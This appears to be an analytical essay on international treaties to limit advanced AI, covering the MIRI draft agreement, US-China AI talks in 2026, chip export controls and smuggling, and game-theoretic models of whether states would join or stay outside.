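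The effect of threatening force is clearest in Syria, because little else changed in the weeks between the American threat and Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the same pressures have failed elsewhere. Egypt has stayed outside the convention despite the revolution of 2011 and the changes of government that followed, and North Korea has withstood both sanctions and threats. A study of late joiners alone would miss these cases and make each cause look more reliable than it is. The hardest causes to separate are having a new government and no longer needing the weapons for security, because a new government can make a country safer, as the leaders of Argentina and Brazil did by opening their nuclear sites to each other.

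## What draft agreements on advanced AI say about states outside them

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers, and researchers have written several model treaties. The most detailed of these would deny states outside it the chips needed for advanced AI and, as a last resort, let members use force against them.

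### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI just before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold another round and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the term AI and puts the next round in November.

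Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's aims, including sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

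Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI should always remain under human control.

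Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The draft treaties would make denying access to chips the main penalty for states that stay outside, but for now the United States is using this measure against China, the other intended founder.

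Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A treaty with many members looks further off, since Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states that considered a declaration on military AI signed it, while the United States and China declined.

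The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a binding convention on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Every party gets the national security exemption and largely decides for itself what counts as national security, so the convention would do little to restrain a government that built a dangerous system for its own army or intelligence services. The United States signed on the first day, and the exemption probably made that easier.

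### Two founders with a veto

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and MIRI's *Summary* goes through its fifteen articles. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writers offer this version as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

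The MIRI agreement would begin with the United States and China. Both would sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously, so either could veto a decision. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and update the limits. Its director-general could change an important threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

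Other states could join the agreement later. The council could also admit states with great power or particular influence over AI, but MIRI expects that it may always consist of just the two founders. Amendments need only the council's consent, so a country without a council seat would accept limits that the United States and China could change without its vote. Its main protection against a change it disliked would be to leave.

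The book version is open to every state from the start. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region. It decides most questions by majority, and no state has a veto. Some decisions need two-thirds, or ten votes, so the ten elected members could pass one of these even if all five permanent members opposed it. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept that. The two-member council suits them much better, but it gives every other government less reason to join.

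India would probably object to the two-member council, as it has long objected to the NPT. But the MIRI draft's limits on AI, unlike the NPT's ban on weapons, would apply equally to the founders. Only the voting would be unequal, and Koremenos's findings suggest that states accept unequal procedures more readily than unequal goals.

Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily join as a state. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. But those inspections began before China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would be a founder of the AI agreement and would have to approve the arrangement in advance.

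### The limits on training and chips

Both versions measure an AI system by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, because nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do. Members could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report the run in advance and open it to inspection. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Further training of an existing model, called post-training, would be illegal above 10²³.

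The versions differ on how a member gets permission for a run in the middle range. MIRI's version requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Under the book version, the member sends its training code to the international agency, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency may extend that period as often as it likes, though a member can appeal.

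These limits are well below what companies have already done. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ban. They want a margin because better methods keep making each operation more productive. On the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a system that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

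10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

which is below the level that members must report. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, as well as research that would help someone evade inspection. Methods that outsiders discover and publish would still be available to everyone.

The other limit is on hardware. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips made by the American company NVIDIA, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. The book version gives members 120 days to find and register every larger cluster and requires them to update the register at least every 90 days.

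The 16-chip threshold supports the training limits by slowing any run on a small hidden cluster. The book version rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, which real clusters do not reach, they would need about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. A member that cheated with one such cluster would have to keep it running undetected that long. An outsider with 10,000 H100s could in theory finish the 10²⁴ FLOP run in 28 hours, which is why the drafts devote so much attention to chips in states that have not joined.

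### Exempted uses

Both versions exempt kinds of work rather than named countries, and any member may use the exemptions. The MIRI agreement allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and its technical body may authorise special training runs for safety research or medicine. Scher and colleagues add self-driving cars to the permitted applications. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats industrial and medical chemicals in much the same way.

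Under the book version, the council could approve an exemption by a two-thirds vote if the director-general judged the activity safe. The exemption could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or let a class of smaller runs proceed with presumed agency approval. Much would depend on how strictly the director-general defined a narrow use, because a general-purpose system can also do medical research.

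Members could also keep using models trained before the agreement, including those far above the new limit, but could not train new ones of that size. This is a little like the NPT's 1967 cut-off, in that the United States and China would keep the advantage of their early start. The effect on other countries would be milder than under the NPT, because companies have released many large models for anyone to download.

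### Denying chips to outsiders

Scher and colleagues think the founding countries would have to take other countries into account. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would reach the same level in perhaps a couple of years.

They expect nearly all other states to follow the two powers once governments understand the risk. They mention security and access to AI computing for permitted uses as inducements, and economic sanctions if these fail. The book version lets members contribute voluntarily to safety research and to beneficial uses of AI in other member states. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund offered reluctant governments more than these voluntary contributions.

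The main penalty for staying out is losing access to advanced AI chips. Under the MIRI agreement, members would need the technical body's approval to sell these chips or the machines that make them, and would use export controls to keep both from outsiders. Article I of the book version, in *If Anyone Builds It*, is blunter, saying that only parties may own or operate chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and that "Non-Parties are denied such access".

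Members can refuse to sell chips to outside states, just as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention refuse to sell certain chemicals to Egypt. But under the third-state rule, they cannot forbid an outside state from owning chips it has already bought or makes itself. Under the book version, members would have to use pressure or force to deal with those chips.

The founders could not enforce a sales ban alone either. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. The Netherlands, and Taiwan in some form, would therefore have to cooperate almost from the start, although the agreement guarantees neither a seat on the council.

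Both versions also oblige members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in states outside the treaty. A member could stay passive while others imposed sanctions, but it could not help the target evade them. The book version encourages, but does not require, members to help detect dangerous work in outside countries. Its requirement that hosts admit challenge inspections within 24 hours can bind only members.

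### From sanctions to force

Article XII covers what members may do if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It applies to both members and non-members. Except in an emergency, a member must first try measures such as trade and financial sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may take what the book version calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing the facilities involved.

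The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must try to limit harm to civilians. It must publicly explain which activity it is targeting and what would lead it to end the action. It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

In both versions, the council decides afterwards whether the action met these conditions. The MIRI agreement requires a unanimous decision, so the council could not condemn an attack by the United States or China without the attacker's own vote. The book version requires only a majority, so the council could rule against a major power.

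A state outside the agreement could become a target without knowingly trying to build superintelligence. The book version presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission has that aim. The presumption would cover a country that never accepted the limits if it trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company had released by January 2025. The member considering an attack would still need to show that force was necessary, but it would make the first judgment itself, as Britain did when it used the naval escape clause of 1930.

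The book version bases the power to use force against outside states on the right of self-defence against armed attack in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but the draft would allow it against a state that is about to start dangerous research. Members cannot solve this by treaty, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the Charter overrides other treaties. A Security Council resolution could make the force lawful, though Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. Without a resolution, the clause would mainly protect an attacking member from other members' reactions.

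The commentary on If Anyone Builds It cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that states do use force in this way, but they don't settle whether the law permits it. The commentary also notes that gathering equipment at a few known sites makes it easier to destroy, as happened at Natanz and Fordow. Under the treaty, however, members would gather their chips in the same way and give the agency the locations. This might make a government that distrusted its rivals hesitate to join, much as China may fear that nuclear inspectors would reveal where to strike.

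The drafters accept these problems because they think one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A footnote to the book version's first article cites the NPT's nuclear-armed holdouts and argues that a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If that is right, an AI treaty cannot allow even one outsider to build a superintelligence, and the case for threatening force is strong. Scher and colleagues argue that even a ten per cent chance of extinction would be enough. A government that thought the danger much smaller, or thought engineers could control such a system, would see the same clause as permission for two powerful countries to bomb its data centres.

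### Leaving the agreement

A member of the MIRI agreement may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the council and the technical body may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate.

This rule would close the gap that North Korea used when it left the NPT and kept its nuclear technology, but it makes leaving much less useful. The departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or accept safeguards on them, and as an outsider it could not buy more. It would still face sanctions or force if it tried to build superintelligence. Helfer argues that easy exit encourages states to join, which suggests that some governments would refuse to join on these terms.

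The rule is also least convincing for China and the United States, the two states that matter most. If either gave notice of withdrawal, it would presumably have to lose its veto before the council could decide how to disarm it. Even then, only the other founder would be strong enough to enforce the decision.

The table sets the MIRI terms beside comparable rules in earlier treaties.

| Point | MIRI agreement | Comparable rule |
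|---|---|---|
| Membership | United States and China first, each with a veto | NPT: five nuclear-weapon states, each able to block amendments |
| Exemptions | Narrow uses such as medicine, for any member | Chemical Weapons Convention: industry, medicine and research |
| Accession | Open to other states, with no guaranteed council seat | NPT: open to others only as non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Outsiders | No advanced AI chips; sanctions, then force | Chemical Weapons Convention: no trade in Schedule 2 chemicals |
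| Exit | 12 months' notice and loss of dangerous capacity | NPT: three months; landmine ban: six months, longer in wartime |

MIRI suggests that governments adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each began to track its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and other countries would join once an agreement existed. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step, but neither government has proposed a limit on training.

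### Other designs

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a scheme that relies on trade restrictions and makes no provision for force. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised AI hardware. The organisation would judge whole countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies.

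An outsider could regain its trade by meeting the standard, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed trade with non-parties that obeyed its limits. Trade limits would also penalise an outsider in proportion to what it wanted to sell, so a country with a large AI industry would have more reason to comply than one with none. However, the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could have its companies certified while its army built something more dangerous. The Council of Europe's convention has the same gap.

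Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty later that year with a simpler main rule, a worldwide ban on building AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Its parties would also negotiate an international agency to enforce the cap. The cap resembles the MIRI agreement's upper limit, but the treaty leaves the hardest question about enforcement until after governments have accepted the ban. That might make governments more willing to sign, but a cautious government would have to stop building such systems before it knew how the parties would deal with a country that continued.

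Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. Developers could continue work above a computation threshold only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits of the models and of the developers' security, and could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. A state would give up much less at first than under the MIRI agreement, so the treaty might attract governments that doubt the danger. But members would have to agree that the danger had arrived just when they had the most to lose by stopping, and a rival outside the treaty could carry on while they paused.

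Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, partly because nobody can reliably tell in advance when a system will become dangerous, and because chips will meanwhile spread to more places. The book version's commentary is more flexible about membership than about timing. It suggests that the United States and China could begin with a narrow treaty between themselves, check each other's compliance directly, and bring in other states until both felt secure.

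## Whether an AI agreement could work without every state

The usual objection to a halt on advanced AI is that some state will stay out and build the dangerous system anyway. It has four premises:

1. A state outside the agreement could build superintelligence.
2. One such system, built anywhere, would endanger every state.
3. The members could not stop an outsider from building it.
4. By stopping their own work, the members would lose whatever lead they had.

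If all four are true, a halt would leave an outsider to build the system. A government that fears superintelligence would then have a reason to keep going, since it might at least build the system more carefully.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind MIRI's draft agreement, accepts the first two premises and worries about the fourth, but rejects the third. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and rented computing could slow outsiders down, detect their projects and, if necessary, disrupt them. The team concedes that outsiders would cause other problems. Members would have to pay to monitor non-member states and might hide their own work there. Researchers could move to those states, and companies there could undercut companies bound by the rules.

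The agreement could be useful even if the third premise is partly true. If an outsider needed fifteen years instead of two, members would gain time to learn how to control such a system. So the important questions are how long a coalition could delay an outsider, and whether it would notice a project in time to act.

### Keeping chips from outsiders

American limits on chip sales to China are the nearest thing to a test, and smugglers have apparently evaded them on a large scale. Prosecutors have charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company, with sending China more than $300 million of servers containing NVIDIA chips (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). They say he told manufacturers that the buyers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where he could ship without an export licence, and then had the servers sent on to China.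 One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million.

Other cases are larger. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that in March prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* counts 17 people charged in six investigations. American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024, but NVIDIA did not add the company to its "no sell" list until June 2025. The government has not charged Megaspeed.

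The MIRI agreement would close the route through Malaysia and Singapore if both countries joined. Members would track every new chip from the factory to a declared site. China, the destination in the Lui and Super Micro cases, would also be a member, and few outsiders could spend as much on smuggled chips as China could. But the chips already smuggled into China would be a problem from the first day, because China would have to declare them and the United States would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

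An outsider may not need to own chips, because it can rent them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. It is therefore hard to tell from a chip's location who is using it. The MIRI draft would let outsiders rent members' chips, since inspectors would monitor the chips regardless of the customer. This is sensible if the monitoring works, because an outsider that can rent has less reason to build its own supply. But in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher, one of the drafters, describes the methods for checking what chips are doing as early-stage research.

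Critics also warn that denying chips to a country encourages it to make its own. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports China's claim that the American limits have only strengthened its AI industry, and adds that Chinese demand for NVIDIA chips still supports a busy smuggling market. Buyers would have little reason to smuggle those chips if Chinese ones were as good and as plentiful. The MIRI team calls China's progress slow but gives no figures, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips.

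A coalition could probably deny chips to outsiders without dozens of smaller states as members, but not without China. If China stayed out, it could eventually supply chips to every other outsider, as it supplied reactors to Pakistan. If it joined, any other state that stayed out would have to reproduce a supply chain that China itself has not yet matched.

### How many chips an outsider would need

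A real training run uses only part of a chip's top speed. At about 40 per cent, an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI agreement's upper limit, would then take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

The table divides this among clusters of different sizes and adds what Scher and colleagues say about finding them.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could others find the cluster? |
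|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 10 months | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | Difficult |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform about twice as fast.

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they could break the limit within a year and are small enough to escape notice. The 27 servers in the Lui case would probably have held eight chips each, or 216 in all, enough to finish a banned run in about four and a half months.

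However, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself produce superintelligence, since companies have already trained larger models without doing so. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP, a figure invented for illustration, 100,000 chips would need about eight years. Scher estimates that one H100 draws as much power as an average home, so the chips would use about as much electricity as 100,000 homes. An outsider could not easily hide such a project, and the coalition would have years to respond. Chip denial therefore protects members well if superintelligence needs far more computation than today's models, but poorly if better methods would make today's amounts enough.

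### How better methods shrink the problem

In the past, as Scher and colleagues note, the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a hundredfold cut is

ln 100 ÷ ln r years

At the historical rate this is 4.2 years. The other rates in the table are assumptions that show the effect of faster progress. The last column is based on the assumption that the coalition stops its own research and outsiders advance a fifth as fast.

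| Yearly improvement | Hundredfold cut at full speed | Hundredfold cut at a fifth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 21 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 8 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 6 years |

If research cut the computing needed for training a hundredfold, 16 chips could do in 18 days what now takes them five years, and inspectors who watched only large clusters would miss them. A ban on training might therefore fail within a few years unless research were banned too. With both bans, the coalition might gain a decade or two, provided that outsiders really did slow down enough.

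There is no good evidence on how much outsiders would slow. The MIRI team thinks an outsider with few chips would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage in computing, which is plausible because testing new methods takes computing power. But Scher and colleagues report a common belief that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so even a few dozen who took their knowledge abroad could make a large difference. Outsiders would also start with everything that members had published.

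Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would have little warning of another such jump in a country it could not inspect.

AI systems may weaken the research ban too. Scher points out that once AI does most AI research, inspectors can no longer check the ban by tracking people. An outsider with a capable existing model might then need far fewer human experts. This is probably the best reason for the drafters' hurry, since each year of delay gives outsiders better models to start from.

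### When the leading state gains by joining

A state that is ahead in AI gives up more by stopping. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed processor, built into AI chips, that could prove how the chips were used or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine when two rival powers would join an agreement on AI and when they would keep to it.

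The model sets the value of the agreement to each state at 1. Winning a race to advanced AI is worth W. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and s is the state's chance of winning if it does not, the state does better by joining when

W × (1 − p) × s < 1

In their example, W is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, so a state joins if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the agreement offers. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. If it valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5, that figure would rise to nearly 38 per cent.

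Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. In this example, its expected value from racing is only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so it could give up something worth 0.1 and still be much better off with the agreement. The leader would then get 1.1, which is enough for it to join. China could perhaps offer more intrusive inspections, or concessions on a subject other than AI.

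The model has only two players, but it can be extended to include an outsider. Let q be the chance that a third state builds the dangerous system despite the agreement, and suppose that this outcome is also worth nothing to the members. The agreement is then worth 1 − q. If the risk from outsiders is 10 per cent, the leader in the example joins only if it puts the chance of catastrophe in a race above 25 per cent. If the risk is 20 per cent, that threshold rises to 33 per cent. Fear of outsiders could therefore keep the leader racing and defeat an agreement, even if no outsider ever builds the system.

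These results depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose their 10 per cent figure partly because the median researcher in a survey of 2,778 gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their model treats losing to a rival and everyone dying as equally bad, though they admit that a government would rather lose. Correcting this would make racing somewhat more attractive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead, so a president who doubts the danger would have little reason to sign it.

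### Would shared fear make enforcement unnecessary?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states would need much less enforcement than the MIRI draft provides. They reason that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then losing control of it would be disastrous, and rivals might attack to stop it. It would also give its controllers enormous power at home. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody build it, and would race only if it expected others to.

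Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state believes with probability r that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10r, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is better when

10r > 1 + r, or r > 1/9

The state needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will comply, so inspections could be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be 50 per cent confident, and if it were worth more than 10, even complete confidence would not be enough.

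The argument is more convincing for the United States and China than for outsiders in general. It applies only to governments that see the danger, and the outsider most likely to build superintelligence is one that does not. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It would then go ahead despite the danger. A member would reason the same way about an outsider, so shared fear holds a coalition together only if members already believe that outsiders are unlikely to succeed.

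The MIRI team cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage against Iran as examples of how to treat states outside an agreement. North Korea is a poor model because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Other countries have lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years, but on MIRI's view they could not survive a similar failure with superintelligence.

The remaining option is force, which critics have good reason to fear. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would probably be unlawful and could start a war worse than most harms AI might cause. A coalition could credibly threaten force against a weak outsider, but much less credibly against Russia.

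Katzke and Futerman's work also suggests that refusing to use force would not remove the danger of war. They expect that a state falling behind in a race would be tempted to attack its rival's data centres before the rival finishes. A coalition that restricted chips early would probably face decisions about using force less often than governments that let the race continue, but it might still face them.

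### A military exemption

Governments will probably ask to exempt their armed forces, as the Council of Europe's AI convention exempts national defence. Suppose the United States and China each exempted one military site with 10,000 H100s. Either site could finish a banned training run every three days, or perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors could not tell whether a site was being used to plan troop supplies or to train a system far above the limit. Every other member with armed forces could claim the same exemption.

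A full exemption would therefore defeat the agreement even if every state joined, because it would recreate the problem of non-signatories inside the coalition, in the two countries best able to build superintelligence.

The MIRI draft takes a better approach by applying the same limits to military sites but checking them differently. Inspectors could rely more on automatic measurements and less on entering the sites. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may think lighter checks unfair.

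Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from the computers that armies use to run AI, so that inspecting one reveals little about the other. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two guard processors, one from each rival bloc, that locks if the two disagree. Each side could then trust the chip without trusting the other side's part of it. But no such chip exists yet, and Scher and colleagues think secure versions of such technology may be two to five years away. Until then, a government would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and switching off its largest military clusters.

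### An exemption for small users

The exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s is easier to defend. Any laboratory or company may use it, and it spares inspectors from visiting thousands of small sites. At present it also does little harm, because such a cluster would need years to reach the banned level.

One risk is that someone combines many exempt clusters. Sixty-three of them contain about 1,000 chips and would cost roughly $31 million at the price MIRI gives. If they could train one model together, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The draft forbids members from linking clusters this way and restricts research into training across scattered sites. It also calls for governments to monitor chip sales but does not require them to register every chip.

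The other risk is that better methods will reduce the number of chips needed. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, one chip could do the work that takes 16 today after about two and a half years. To maintain the same protection, the coalition would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered equipment that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that it would be wrong to do so.

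The small-user exemption is safe only while the research ban works. The coalition should probably review the exemption's threshold on a fixed schedule, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did with critical uses. Scher put the threshold at eight H100s in his 2025 talk, and the later draft mentions eight as a possible fallback.

### Taiwan's position

Taiwan's absence would matter most, because Taiwan makes the chips that the coalition wants to withhold. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make all of these processors. Tracking new chips would be fairly easy if inspectors could watch those factories, but almost impossible without Taiwan's consent.

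Taiwan already enforces some export limits. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over illegal exports of NVIDIA chips to China. Taiwan would find it hard to refuse the United States because it needs Dutch machines, American chip designs and American protection. The drafters hope it would admit inspectors, as it does for its nuclear sites.

Taiwan would have to give up more under the MIRI terms than it does under nuclear inspection, because China would gain power over its most valuable industry. China would have a veto on the Executive Council, while Taiwan would have no vote. The council could limit the number of AI chips produced each year. Any transfer of chip-making machines would also need its unanimous approval, so China could stop TSMC from buying new equipment.

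A workable arrangement would probably need to give Taiwan some protection against this. The United States and China could agree in advance that TSMC may replace its machines and produce up to a fixed number of chips, and that neither country can change those terms alone. China might resist because this would look like treating Taiwan as a state. But it would also have a strong reason to accept, since without inspectors in Taiwan it could not rule out that the United States was secretly buying more chips.
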